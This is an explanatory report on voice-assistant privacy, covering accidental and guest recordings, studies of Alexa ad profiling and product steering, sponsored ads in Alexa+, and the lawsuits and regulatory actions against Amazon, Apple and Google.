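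House sellers have a stronger motive to listen. KSL's *Touring a home for sale?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,000 Americans that the loan marketplace LendingTree commissioned in June 2026. Among recent sellers, 56% said they had left recording devices on while their home was for sale, and about one in five admitted wanting to hear what buyers said. The figures include cameras, so they don't show how many sellers used a voice assistant. But an estate agent described a seller who watched on a phone as buyers next to an active smart hub insulted the paintwork and boasted about how low their offer would be. The seller rejected the offer immediately.

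Alexa's settings give owners little reason to protect their guests. An owner who chooses "Don't save recordings" protects guests but loses Voice ID. Lau and colleagues suggested a guest mode, in which the device would answer an unfamiliar voice without keeping a record of the request. Owners could then keep their personalised features, although the device would have to compare every voice with its stored profiles.

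### Children

More than four in ten American parents with children aged two to eight said their family used a smart speaker, according to Common Sense Media's *Common Sense/SurveyMonkey Poll Reveals Privacy Is a Top Concern for Families* (2019). A speaker is especially useful to young children because they can ask it questions before they can read or type. Their parents accept the terms for them, sometimes without knowing what the maker keeps. One owner in Malkin and colleagues' survey was "kind of shocked" to hear their son's voice in a recording.

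Parents differ on whether to keep recordings of their children. Among the American owners who wanted to delete at least one recording, 13.5% gave a child's voice as a reason. German owners were less inclined to delete recordings of children than recordings of guests, false activations or requests about money. One parent told Lau and colleagues that old recordings were like baby pictures, because the children would eventually stop talking that way. Deleting recordings by default, with an option to save them, would suit both the parents who want them gone and those who want to keep them, though the children might later wish their parents had chosen differently.

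Teenagers can understand the settings and object to them, but often have no power to change them. Campbell and Shrestha note that parents control the shared speaker in many homes, and that young people may feel pressure to follow the household's rules even when they are more worried than their parents. Teenagers can mute the speaker, but then it stops responding to everyone else too.

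## Were recordings used for advertising and sales?

Amazon uses records of what people ask Alexa to do when it decides which ads to show them, and it has said so since 2022. It also sells advertisers places in Alexa's answers. Researchers who looked for covert recording have not found it, though many people suspect that their devices secretly listen to private conversations and choose ads to match.

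People often treat these accusations as one, although the evidence for them is very different. The claim about secret listening rests largely on people's accounts of suspicious ads, while Amazon openly promotes advertising on Alexa to advertisers.

### Do devices listen in secret?

Some of the people who sued Apple over Siri said they saw ads for products after talking about them. Two named Air Jordan trainers and the Olive Garden restaurant chain, and another named a surgical treatment he had discussed with his doctor, according to iClarified (2025). The lawsuit alleged that Siri recorded conversations when nobody had said the wake word, and that some of those conversations reached advertisers, according to Fortune's *Apple agrees to pay $95 million to settle lawsuit alleging Siri eavesdrops* (2025). Google Assistant users similarly complained of ads after false activations, according to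 Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). Both companies denied wrongdoing and settled, so neither case went to trial.

In *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (2025), Apple said it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles, let advertisers use the data or sold it to anyone.

An ad that follows a conversation is weak evidence by itself. People talk about many products and see many ads, so some will match by chance. Suppose that 10 million people each mention a product one day, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing an ad for it that week for unrelated reasons:

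10,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 10,000 people

All 10,000 would have a convincing story, and the other 9,990,000 would have noticed nothing. Advertisers may also have learned of a person's interest another way. Someone considering surgery, for example, may well have searched for the treatment online.

In *Panoptispy*, Pan, Ren and colleagues (2018) looked for covert recording by phone apps. They examined the code of 17,260 Android apps and then ran about 9,100 that might be able to send out recordings. A program tapped through each app while the researchers captured the phone's internet traffic and searched it for pictures, video and sound. According to Gizmodo, they found no app that unexpectedly switched on the microphone or sent audio. They did find apps that recorded the phone's screen and sent the recordings to outside companies.

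The test had large gaps. As Android Authority pointed out, the phones sat in a closet away from human voices, so an app that listened for mentions of a product such as cat food would have had nothing to detect. Pan and colleagues did not examine what apps do in the background. Because they searched for media files, they would also have missed an app that turned speech into text on the phone and sent only the text. They tested apps, whereas the lawsuits were about the assistants that Apple and Google build into phones.

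The 2020 laboratory tests of smart speakers are more relevant because researchers played speech to the devices for days. They found no constant recording or secret wake words, although they could not check Apple's HomePod as thoroughly as the others.

Cox Media Group, an American media and marketing company, offered small businesses a service called "Active Listening", which it claimed picked up conversations through smart devices and aimed local ads at the people talking. The claim seemed to confirm the public's suspicion, but in May 2026 the FTC alleged that the service used no voice data. According to its complaints, Cox and two smaller firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The companies settled, and the FTC (2026) made its orders final in August.

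Accidental recordings are harder to rule out as a source of ads, because a device doesn't have to listen constantly to make them. If an assistant mistakes part of a conversation for a request, and its maker builds advertising profiles from requests, the conversation could affect the profile. Nobody appears to have tested this, though it would not be difficult. Researchers could play conversations about dog food to one smart speaker and conversations about gardening to another, with the same sounds known to cause false activations in both, and compare the ads each account receives.

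### What requests reveal to advertisers

The evidence is much better for requests that people make on purpose. In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022), Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues used ten Echos to simulate ten people, each with a separate Amazon account and internet address. Nine of these personas each used Alexa "skills" (apps from outside companies) in a single category, such as fashion, dating or pets. The researchers installed the 50 skills with the most reviews in each category and played the sample commands in a synthetic voice. The tenth persona, the control, used no skills.

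The researchers then visited 200 websites in browsers signed in to the same accounts. Many sites auction their ad space while the page loads, and a common system called header bidding makes the bids visible in the visitor's browser. Advertisers usually bid more for a visitor they know something about, so higher bids suggest that they have received information about that person. The team collected bids six times after installing the skills and 25 times after using them.

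Installing the skills made no clear difference to the bids. After Alexa received the commands, all nine personas attracted higher bids than the control, and the difference was statistically significant for six. The table shows how many times higher the bids were, calculated from the figures in Iqbal and colleagues.

| Skills used | Median bid, relative to control | Mean bid, relative to control | Significant? |
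|---|---|---|---|
| Pets and animals | 5.2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Religion and spirituality | 4.0 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Connected car | 3.3 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Dating | 3.3 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Navigation and trip planning | 3.3 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Fashion and style | 3.0 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Smart home | 2.4 | 1.4 | No |
| Wine and beverages | 2.2 | 2.0 | No |
| Health and fitness | 1.9 | 2.0 | No |

The paper's abstract reports a larger difference, with bids up to 30 times higher, but it compares the highest bids for the health persona with the control's average. The health persona was also one of the three without a significant difference overall. The medians in the table better reflect what advertisers typically bid.

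Each category had only one persona, so a quirk of one account could look like an effect of the skills. That is less likely because the accounts attracted similar bids until Alexa received the commands. The navigation persona's Echo had contacted no company except Amazon, so advertisers probably learned about that persona through Amazon, but Iqbal and colleagues could not see how the information travelled.

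Amazon's files supported the result. When the researchers requested the data Amazon held on each account, the fashion persona's file listed fashion and beauty products among its interests. Some inferences were odd, such as DIY tools for the health persona, and Amazon returned no interests for six of the nine personas. One of the health persona's skills reported on air quality, and that persona saw an Amazon ad for a dehumidifier seven times, which no other persona did.

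*Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues, 2024) tested the assistants directly, without skills. Over 20 months, the researchers made 24,530 queries from new Amazon, Google and Apple accounts, using some web searches for comparison. Each set of queries suggested a trait or interest, such as renting a home or shopping for pet supplies. The researchers then checked how each company had labelled the accounts. Amazon and Google profiled users from their spoken requests, but Apple's data contained no such labels for Siri. This is consistent with Apple's denial but doesn't prove it, because the researchers could see only the data Apple supplied.

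Google's profiles were often guesses. Of 200 new, unused accounts, 195 already had the labels "Homeowners" and "Not Parents", and 194 had "Moderately High Income". Spoken requests affected these demographic labels but apparently not Google's separate list of a user's interests. Google lets people view, change and delete their labels. Amazon users have to file a data request to see the interests Amazon has inferred, and they cannot correct them directly.

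### What Amazon said about recordings and ads

Between 2017 and 2019, Amazon spokespeople told journalists three times that the company did not use voice recordings for targeted advertising. In 2020 a senior vice-president said on television that Amazon was "not experimenting" yet with using Alexa data for ads. These statements come from a complaint by two Alexa owners, as summarised in *Gray v. Amazon.com*, the order in which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed their lawsuit.

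IAPP's *Class-action lawsuit alleges Amazon's Alexa uses voice commands to send targeted ads* (2022) reports that Amazon questioned the accuracy of a draft study released by Iqbal and colleagues in April 2022, but confirmed that customers' requests to Alexa help it select ads. Amazon said that a request for paper towels produces both a recording and an order, and that it uses the record of the order for advertising, as it would for an order on its website, but not the recording.

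The study doesn't contradict this. Iqbal and colleagues measured what happened after a persona used skills, and they accepted that Amazon was not using recordings directly to target ads, although it had patented the idea. But Amazon's examples of the records that inform ads were purchases and songs. The personas had only used skills, so those records seem to cover more than what people buy or play.

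Amazon's distinction matters, because a recording can also reveal someone's accent, mood or cough, and who else is in the room. But most people who asked about recordings probably wanted to know whether talking to Alexa would affect the ads they saw. Talking to Alexa did affect those ads, but Amazon's denials would have led people to conclude the opposite.

The two owners, James Gray and Scott Horton, sued in June 2022, claiming that Amazon had misled them. Judge Barbara Rothstein dismissed the case the following January because she concluded that Amazon's documents permitted it to use even the recordings for advertising. She therefore did not have to decide whether it had done so. Alexa's terms of use incorporate Amazon's general Privacy Notice, which lists voice recordings among the personal information Amazon collects and states in another section that Amazon uses personal information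 to show "interest-based ads".

The judge did not decide whether the denials were deceptive, because neither plaintiff claimed to have seen or heard them before suing. Amazon won because its terms allowed a practice that its spokespeople had denied. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *Gray v. Amazon.com* (2024), an unpublished decision that does not set a precedent.

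The decision settled what these customers had legally agreed to, which can differ from what a user would have accepted if plainly informed. Iqbal and colleagues had found that neither Amazon's Alexa privacy page nor its device FAQs, where a worried owner would probably look, mentioned using Alexa interactions for ads. Amazon added this to both after the draft appeared. Alexa's terms also have the registered user agree on behalf of everyone else who uses the account, so a guest who asks for a song can affect the host's ads without having read or accepted anything.

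The FTC set a higher standard for consent in the Cox case, saying that clicking through mandatory terms does not count as opting in to the use of voice data from people's homes. But it was describing a service that supposedly monitored private conversations, which is far more invasive than noting an order for paper towels. The case was settled, so no court ruled on the point.

Meta now uses people's conversations with Meta AI, whether spoken or typed, to personalise the posts and ads on its apps. It announced the change in October 2025, to take effect on 16 December. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may then see ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to select ads. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea.

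A conversation can reveal much more than an order, especially when people talk to the assistant as they would to a friend, which Meta's contractors had noticed them doing. Meta gave notice, whereas Amazon's Alexa pages explained the practice only after researchers had reported it. But Meta offered no setting to exclude conversations from ad personalisation, so people who objected had to stop using Meta AI.

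### Why a single spoken answer gives the maker more power

An assistant can also serve its maker by steering what people buy. Someone who asks an Echo for batteries usually hears about one product, while a search on Amazon's website shows a page of products to compare.

Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, in you, I trust!*, give a simple way to estimate the difference. They assume that a shopper reads down a page of results and has a 35% chance of clicking on each one reached, a figure based on how often Amazon shoppers click on the top result. A product's exposure relative to the top result is then:

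exposure = (1 − 0.35)^(rank − 1)

For the sixth product on the page, this gives 0.65⁵, or about 0.12, so it gets roughly an eighth of the top product's attention. If Alexa chooses that product instead, its exposure rises to 1 and every other product's falls to 0. The shopper never hears about the alternatives, so the maker no longer has to persuade anyone to scroll past them.

The older Alexa also added the product it chose to the customer's Amazon cart by default. The customer could review it there or say "order it now". A default like this can seem like a recommendation, and Alexa usually gave a reason for it, such as the product being "Amazon's Choice" or "a top result".

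Dash and colleagues tested how well these choices served shoppers by asking an Echo Dot to buy 1,000 different things from Amazon's Indian store. They ran each search on the website at the same moment, from the same account, and ignored the sponsored results. Alexa chose the website's top result only 32% of the time.

The phrase "a top result" was especially misleading. Of 100 people surveyed, 62 took it to mean the first result. Alexa used the phrase for 251 products, but only 19% of them were the first result on the website. About half were sixth or lower, and 66 were not on the first page.

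The "Amazon's Choice" label was more reliable. Amazon describes products with this label as highly rated, well priced and ready to ship. All 662 that Alexa chose under it had an average rating of at least four stars out of five. But only 23% were among the five cheapest on the page, which is how most survey respondents understood "well priced".

The researchers then took 30 searches where Alexa's choice differed from the website's top result and asked the same 100 people which product they would rather buy. They preferred the top result 73% of the time. Because the researchers picked only searches where the two differed, this doesn't mean that Alexa disappointed shoppers in 73% of all purchases. If the preference held for all the searches where they differed, the share would be about half:

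0.68 × 0.73 ≈ 0.50

Most of those surveyed were men in their twenties who knew Amazon well, so other shoppers might have chosen differently.

The study shows that Alexa often chose products that shoppers would not have chosen, but it doesn't show that Amazon profited from the difference. Alexa may have given more weight to fast delivery, for example, and Amazon also produces the website's ranking, so it isn't a neutral standard. Amazon's interests could still conflict with the shopper's. In one published transcript, Alexa responded to a request for a hiking backpack by recommending one from AmazonBasics, Amazon's own brand, as "Amazon's Choice". A single example can't establish favouritism; researchers would have to compare how often Alexa chose Amazon's own brands with how often it chose similar products from other companies.

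After answering a question, Alexa may also add "By the way" and describe another feature that the user didn't ask about. Some of these suggestions are useful, since a voice assistant has no menu showing what it can do. Others mainly interrupt, and the user has to hear at least the start of a suggestion before rejecting it. There appears to be no public count of how often Alexa makes these suggestions or how many of them promote Amazon's products and services.

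### The ads inside Alexa+

Amazon has since made paid placement part of the conversation. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) describes the formats that advertisers could buy by June 2026:

| Where the ad appears | What happens |
|---|---|
| Alexa+ on Echo and other devices | A sponsored product appears in the answer to a request such as "show me mirrorless cameras" |
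| Alexa+ on Echo Show devices, which have screens | A sponsored film or programme appears when someone asks what to watch |
| Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in Amazon's store | Sponsored products and brands appear within the conversation |
| Amazon's search results and product pages | A sponsored prompt invites the shopper to start a conversation about a product or brand |

If a company already runs sponsored ads, Amazon automatically enrols it in the Alexa+ format. These ads can be spoken or appear as still images. A customer can ask for more information about a displayed product or say "add it to my cart". Amazon tells advertisers that this is an advantage over ads that send customers to another website, because Alexa can complete the sale.

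Amazon argues that the ads help people find products that suit them. Someone who asks for a camera wants to hear about cameras, and the best one may come from a company that paid to advertise it. Amazon could also choose an ad from a request for "mirrorless cameras" without a profile of the customer, so ads in conversations could have led it to use less personal data. But Amazon Ads tells advertisers that its "trillions of signals" from people's shopping, browsing and purchases make its recommendations more relevant.

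In another of its examples, a parent tells Alexa that they need the best lamp for their child's room. Amazon calls this "a fundamentally engaging advertising moment". But the parent has asked for advice and would expect the answer to depend on the lamps. Amazon has a conflict of interest because it gains if a sponsored lamp comes up instead of a better one. With films, Amazon can earn money from both the ad and the rental.

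On a website, a small "sponsored" label lets shoppers give an ad less weight and look at the next result. A voice assistant has to say the label aloud, and the listener has to catch it. Amazon doesn't explain in its announcement how Alexa+ identifies spoken ads to listeners.

Amazon reports that nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with a sponsored prompt continue the conversation about that brand, and that adding prompts to one type of ad raises purchases by 6%. These figures show advertisers that the prompts work, but they don't measure whether shoppers bought better products, paid more or regretted the purchase.

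Nobody appears to have measured how often Alexa+ includes sponsored products in its answers, whether listeners recognise them as ads, or whether payment changes which products Alexa+ recommends. Dash and colleagues tested the older Alexa, and Iqbal and colleagues studied ads on websites rather than on the Echo. Outside researchers could repeat the 1,000 shopping requests with Alexa+ and record which answers were sponsored. Amazon could learn more by giving a random group of customers Alexa+ without ads and comparing what they bought, paid and returned with the same data for other customers.

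## What have courts and regulators decided?

No court appears to have held a trial on whether a maker broke the law by recording people by mistake. Apple and Google agreed to pay a total of $163 million to settle two American lawsuits over such recordings, and neither admitted wrongdoing. The most detailed ruling came in *Garner v. Amazon* in March 2026. A judge in Seattle rejected the claims of people who had registered an Alexa device, but let three people who hadn't registered one continue with theirs.

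### What Apple and Google paid

The plaintiffs in *Lopez v. Apple* sued in August 2019, soon after The Guardian reported that contractors were listening to Siri recordings. According to Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025), they alleged that Siri recorded conversations when nobody had said "Hey Siri" or pressed a button, and that Apple shared the recordings with contractors and advertisers. Apple denied the allegations but agreed to settle for $95 million. Judge Jeffrey White gave the settlement final approval on 16 October 2025, according to *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million* by Lowey, a law firm that represented the plaintiffs.

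Apple's settlement covered Americans whose private conversations the company had obtained through an unintended Siri activation between September 2014 and December 2024. Claimants could receive up to $20 per device for up to five devices. Few people could have been sure they qualified, because Apple gave users no log of Siri's recordings.

Apple also had to confirm that it had permanently deleted the individual Siri recordings it collected before October 2019, and to publish a page explaining how users opt in to sharing new ones. The deletion helped people who never filed a claim, but it covered only old recordings. Press coverage had led Apple to change how it handled new recordings six years before the court approved the settlement, and Apple had suspended human review before anyone sued, according to Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?*

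The Google Assistant case began in July 2019 and came closer to a trial, which the court had scheduled for September 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, reports that the plaintiffs claimed Google's devices recorded people without the wake word, that sounds such as breaking glass could also activate them, and that outside contractors received the recordings. The claims survived Google's three attempts to have them dismissed, which means only that Google's conduct could have been unlawful if the allegations were true. Google denied the allegations and settled to avoid the risk and cost of continuing the case, according to Insurance Journal.

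In an American class action, a few people sue on behalf of a larger group, and a judge first decides whether the group's claims are similar enough to handle together. Judge Beth Labson Freeman certified a class of people who had bought Google's devices. She refused to certify classes for people whom Google Assistant had recorded by mistake or whose recordings reviewers had heard. The settlement pays all of them, but unequally. Each claimant receives a number of points, which determines the payment:

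payment = claimant's points × (money left after costs ÷ all claimants' points)

The *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California gives buyers four points for each Google-made device, up to three devices. People whom Google recorded by mistake, or whose recordings it disclosed to an outside reviewer, get one point. A buyer with three devices who also belongs to the second group therefore gets 13 points, the maximum under the *Plan of Allocation* (2026).

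So someone who bought a phone that never recorded anything by mistake can receive four times as much as someone whose private conversation reached a contractor. PPC Land explains that the points reflect the strength of each group's legal position. That makes sense as an estimate of what each group could have won, since only the buyers had a certified class, but it also means that most of the money is paid for purchases rather than recordings.

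The settlement includes people who live with a Google Assistant user, but not visitors who neither have an Assistant device nor live with someone who does. Those visitors get no money but can still sue. Everyone the settlement includes gave up the right to sue over these claims unless they opted out, even if they never heard of the settlement.

Freeman approved the settlement on 13 October 2026, after a hearing on 1 October. About 1.49 million people filed claims. Rijo reports that buyers can expect roughly $18 to $56 each and people in the privacy group about $2 to $10. *Google Assistant $68M Settlement* (Levine, 2026) had reported a higher estimate from the administrator, of $32 to $80 per device. The lawyers receive $22.7 million in fees and about $1 million in costs. Freeman overruled seven objections and halved the awards for the four people who led the case, to $5,000 each. Nobody receives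 money until the court enters a final judgment.

Google asked the court to send many of its customers to private arbitration, but a judge ruled in January 2024 that it had waited too long. In February 2025, when more than 69,000 people left the class action to go to arbitration themselves, Google tried to stop them and lost, according to Law360's *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation*. Arbitration usually helps a company because it keeps customers from suing together, but tens of thousands of separate cases can cost the company a great deal in fees.

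### Why registered Alexa users lost

*Garner v. Amazon* went further than the other two cases because Judge Robert Lasnik ruled on evidence about what Amazon had told its customers. In July 2025 he had let registered users sue as a class under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025). To win, they had to prove that Amazon committed an unfair or deceptive act in its business, that the act affected the public interest, and that it injured their business or property.

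A company can break this law without meaning to deceive anyone, because the test is what overall impression its statements would leave on a reasonable consumer. The plaintiffs wanted Judge Lasnik to ignore Amazon's FAQs because customers don't have to accept them. He refused because the plaintiffs accused Amazon of leaving information out, and the FAQs were easy to find and clearly written. The table lists his conclusions from the March 2026 order of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington.

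| What the plaintiffs said Amazon failed to disclose | What Lasnik decided |
|---|---|
| Devices sometimes activate by mistake | Amazon disclosed this during registration |
| How often they do so | Amazon had said nothing that became misleading without a figure |
| Recordings include sound from just before the wake word | The FAQs had disclosed this since 2014 |
| Amazon keeps and uses recordings from false activations, and people may review them | The FAQs had disclosed this since at least 2019; he assumed that Amazon had misled people for some of the period |
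| Amazon keeps data indefinitely and uses it to improve other services | Amazon disclosed this clearly and repeatedly |
| Deletion requests sometimes failed, and transcripts remained | He assumed that Amazon's promise was misleading |
| Amazon's security measures covered few of the workers with access | The plaintiffs identified no misleading statement about security |

In the table, "assumed" means that Lasnik accepted something for the sake of argument, without finding that it had happened, and asked whether the plaintiffs could still win.

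None of the plaintiffs had been affected by the practices that might have been deceptive. Amazon produced undisputed evidence that nobody had reviewed any recordings from false activations on their accounts. None of the plaintiffs said they had tried to delete a recording, so the failed deletions had not affected them.

The plaintiffs also argued that Amazon had taken valuable voice data without paying for it. Judge Lasnik assumed they could prove this was an injury, but they still had to show that it would not have happened without the deception. They offered no evidence that they had read the documents they called misleading, so he concluded those documents could not have caused their loss.

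Amazon's documents therefore helped it even if few customers had read them, while the plaintiffs lost partly because they had no evidence of having done so. These points are consistent because whether a company's statements could deceive the public depends on what people could find, but a customer who claims the statements harmed them must have relied on them. Without that requirement, anyone could sue over a statement that had never influenced them.

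However, the reasoning works better for a false promise than for an omission. Someone who deletes a recording after reading that deletion is permanent can point to the sentence that misled them, which is impossible when the complaint is that Amazon never mentioned a practice. But if Amazon had printed on the Echo's box that it kept recordings made by mistake, some people might not have bought one, including people who never read terms of use.

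Even so, about half of the owners Malkin and colleagues surveyed didn't know how long the makers kept recordings. Lasnik's ruling means Amazon had made the information available, which is a much lower standard than making sure people knew.

Unlike these plaintiffs, the government can act against a deceptive promise without finding a customer who lost money. In *United States v. Amazon*, it relied on the same kind of failed deletions that did not help the Garner plaintiffs.

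In April 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lasnik to reinstate the class claim, arguing that he had ignored competing evidence about how clearly Amazon disclosed false activations. Amazon opposed the request on 15 May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*. No ruling on it appears to be public.

### Why three bystanders can continue

Wiretap laws forbid intercepting private conversations without consent. In 2022, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed registered Alexa users' wiretap claims because they had accepted Amazon's terms (*Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). In 2026, four people who lived with an Alexa device registered by someone else were still pursuing such claims, and Amazon argued that they had also agreed to recording.

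Amazon's argument succeeded against Michael McNealy of New Hampshire. He and his wife had bought their first device together, he let her use his name for anything to do with electronics, and she set up features he had asked for. Lasnik concluded that she had registered a device on behalf of both of them. Lorlie Tesoriero of Washington had also left technology to her spouse, but her husband appeared to have bought and set up their device without involving her. Lasnik decided Amazon had not proved that her husband acted for her.

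Amazon also relied on the clause in its terms that makes the registered user agree on behalf of everyone else who uses Alexa under the account. Lasnik rejected this argument for Tesoriero and two other bystanders, Ricky Babani of Florida and Caron Watkins of Maryland. Their rights came from wiretap laws, not from Amazon's contract, and using an appliance that somebody else bought doesn't show that a person knows about its contract.

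Amazon's last argument was that Tesoriero had consented by using Alexa. Washington's Supreme Court had decided that a man consented to the recording of his emails because email works only by making a recording. Lasnik accepted the comparison for requests, since a person who asks Alexa for the weather is talking to a machine that has to record the question. But when two people talk to each other at home, they aren't using any technology, and a false activation records them anyway. Lasnik also wrote that Tesoriero's consent was not established just because Amazon's policies were "somewhere on the internet."

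She could sue only over recordings made before the lawsuit began in 2021. By then she clearly knew about false activations, and she went on living with the device, so Lasnik held that she had consented to any later recordings. This makes sense for someone who can unplug the speaker or ask for its removal, but it is harsher on a teenager, lodger or partner who has no say over whether it stays. It also means that bystanders may lose the ability to sue as false activations become common knowledge, even if the devices keep recording them just as often.

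Washington's law covers devices "designed to record" conversations, and Amazon argued that Alexa isn't designed to record conversations meant for someone else. Judge Lasnik replied that Alexa is designed to record speech, and that under this law it doesn't matter whether a particular recording was an accident. He gave more weight to the argument that many false activations record only a few unintelligible sounds, which don't count as a conversation. Someone will have to examine Tesoriero's recordings one by one to determine whether they captured conversations.

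Under the federal wiretap law, by contrast, the interception must be intentional. Amazon can point out that it didn't want these recordings and spent money to prevent them. The plaintiffs can reply that Amazon sold the devices knowing that about one recording in a hundred would be a mistake. Lasnik left it to a trial to decide whether knowing that mistaken recordings will happen, without wanting them, is enough to make them intentional.

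The three remaining plaintiffs have to sue as individuals. MLex reports that Lasnik refused in 2025 to certify a class of people who had not registered a device, because the plaintiffs had no way to work out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person. Registered users have an account history, but a guest's voice is mixed in with everyone else's. Software could sort the recordings by comparing voices, but it would have to identify people who had never agreed to let Amazon record them. So the bystanders have the stronger legal claims but would find it much harder to sue together, and few people would pay for a lawsuit over a handful of short recordings.

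### Voiceprints in Illinois

The largest potential liability comes from the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers voiceprints (stored descriptions of a voice that can identify the speaker). Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and how long it will keep the data, and it must get a written release.

To set up Voice ID, which lets Alexa recognise who is speaking, users read several phrases aloud and agree that Amazon may "create, use, improve, and store" their Voice ID. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs in *Wilcosky v. Amazon* argue that this agreement wasn't enough because Amazon never told them it would create a voiceprint or collect biometric data. Amazon denies the allegations and has argued that a Voice ID is not a voiceprint.

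Amazon has a reasonable point on consent, since someone who reads phrases aloud so that Alexa can recognise their voice understands more than someone who ignores a privacy policy. But the law also requires Amazon to say how long it will keep the data, which people can't guess from a feature's name.

On 6 November 2025, the federal court in Chicago certified a class of everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since June 2014. Amazon acknowledged that about 1.18 million users with Illinois billing addresses had enrolled in Voice ID between 2017 and 2023. The court rejected one proposed class representative because he had enrolled years after the lawsuit began, when he should have known what he was agreeing to; knowledge of the practice had also weakened Tesoriero's claim.

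The law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. If everyone who enrolled proved one violation, Amazon would owe between:

1,180,000 × $1,000 = $1.18 billion

1,180,000 × $5,000 = $5.9 billion

No court has yet found that Amazon owes anything in the lawsuit over Alexa's voice ID. A first mediation ended without a settlement in February 2026, and in March a federal appeals court refused to hear Amazon's challenge to the class, according to the updated timeline in *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025). The two sides scheduled a second mediation for 29 October 2026, but no result appears to be public. Apple faces a similar case over Siri, in which an Illinois state judge has also certified a class (Top Class Actions, 2026).

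### Europe's different question

American courts have mostly considered whether makers disclosed what they did with users' data, while European law also requires makers to have a good enough reason for doing it.

On 1 August 2019, Hamburg's data protection authority opened proceedings to stop Google's reviewers from listening to Google Assistant recordings, three weeks after the Flemish broadcaster VRT NWS reported on the reviewers. Google's European headquarters is in Ireland, so the Irish regulator normally takes the lead in regulating it. EU law lets another country's authority act alone in urgent cases, but only for up to three months. Google told the Hamburg authority that it would not have people transcribe recordings anywhere in the EU for at least three months. The American lawsuit, which began in July 2019, took seven years to reach an approved settlement.

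In its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants, the European Data Protection Board treats product improvement as separate from answering a request, so a maker that keeps recordings to improve its product needs a separate legal justification, such as consent. The Board also wants makers to delete recordings from false activations, whereas in *Garner* it was enough that Amazon had disclosed that it kept them.

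But guidelines protect people only if national authorities enforce them, and no European regulator appears to have fined a maker over a voice assistant's recordings. Thomas Le Bonniec, the former Siri reviewer, complained in 2020 that regulators had done nothing about Apple. Novyny.LIVE's *Apple faces French investigation over Siri user privacy breach*, citing Politico, reports that the Irish regulator closed the matter in 2022 without opening an investigation.

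On 13 February 2025 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, filed a criminal complaint against Apple with the Paris prosecutor, using Le Bonniec's testimony. The complaint alleged invasion of privacy and unlawful data processing, according to *Plainte de la LDH auprès du parquet de Paris contre Apple*, which the French member of parliament Latombe addressed to the government. In October, prosecutors confirmed that they were investigating and had assigned the case to a cybercrime unit, according to Reuters' *French prosecutors probe Apple's Siri following complaint* (2025).

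Apple pointed to its January 2025 statement about Siri and privacy but declined to comment further, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Faces Probe in France Over Voice Recordings Made by Siri* (2025). SC Media reports that Le Bonniec wants the investigators to establish how many recordings Apple has made since 2014 and where it keeps them. Police can demand such records, which outsiders have never had. No charges or other results appear to be public, and opening an investigation doesn't mean prosecutors have found an offence.

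A group of French iPhone users has also started a civil action against Apple. They want a court to recognise their complaints and order refunds for their devices, according to The Connexion's *French iPhone users bring group action against Apple*.

### How large were the penalties?

The sums look large until one compares them with the companies' income or the number of people affected.

| Case | Amount | For comparison |
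|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Amazon*, settled in 2023 | $25 million | About 35 minutes of Amazon's annual revenue |
| *Lopez v. Apple*, settled | $95 million | About 12 hours of Apple's profits |
| Google Assistant, settled | $68 million | About 21 cents for each person the plaintiffs thought Google had affected |
| *Wilcosky v. Amazon*, undecided | $1.18 billion or more if the whole class wins | At least 47 times Amazon's 2023 penalty |

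Fortune (2025) reports that Apple had made $705 billion in profit since September 2014, or about $7.8 million an hour. heise online's *How revealing is Google Assistant?* gives the estimate by the plaintiffs in the Google case of 60 million buyers and 266 million other people, which together would be almost every American. Google disputed this estimate, but if it was right, fewer than one in 200 of those people filed a claim.

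The plaintiffs' lawyers in *Lopez* had estimated that Apple might have to pay about $1.5 billion if it lost at trial, so they settled for about 6% of that. If they had cared only about the average result, this would have been a fair price for a 6% chance of winning:

0.063 × $1.5 billion ≈ $95 million

Lawyers also settle to avoid years of delay and the risk of getting nothing, so they may have thought their chances were better than the discount implies. Still, it suggests that they saw serious weaknesses in the case.

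A penalty can be adequate even if it is a small share of a company's revenue. Recording a few seconds of unintelligible sound does little harm if nobody plays it back, and Amazon had to delete data and keep records for years as well as pay $25 million. But to discourage a practice, a penalty has to cost a company more than the practice earns, allowing for the chance that the company isn't caught. No maker has published what its recordings are worth, so outsiders can't tell whether any of these sums was enough.

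The Illinois law avoids part of this problem because it sets a minimum sum for each violation, so plaintiffs don't have to prove what a voiceprint is worth. But damages may far exceed any harm, especially if most of the class like the feature and would have consented to it if given a better explanation. Amazon could owe 47 times as much for describing Voice ID badly as it paid to settle allegations that it kept children's recordings and failed to honour deletion requests.

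### What a maker can do by disclosing it

Lasnik's ruling and the dismissal of *Gray v. Amazon* together suggest that in much of the United States, a maker can keep its adult customers' requests indefinitely, train its software on them and use them to choose ads, as long as it discloses these practices in its terms and FAQs. Disclosure appears to be enough even if customers don't read it and the maker offers no setting to turn the practices off.

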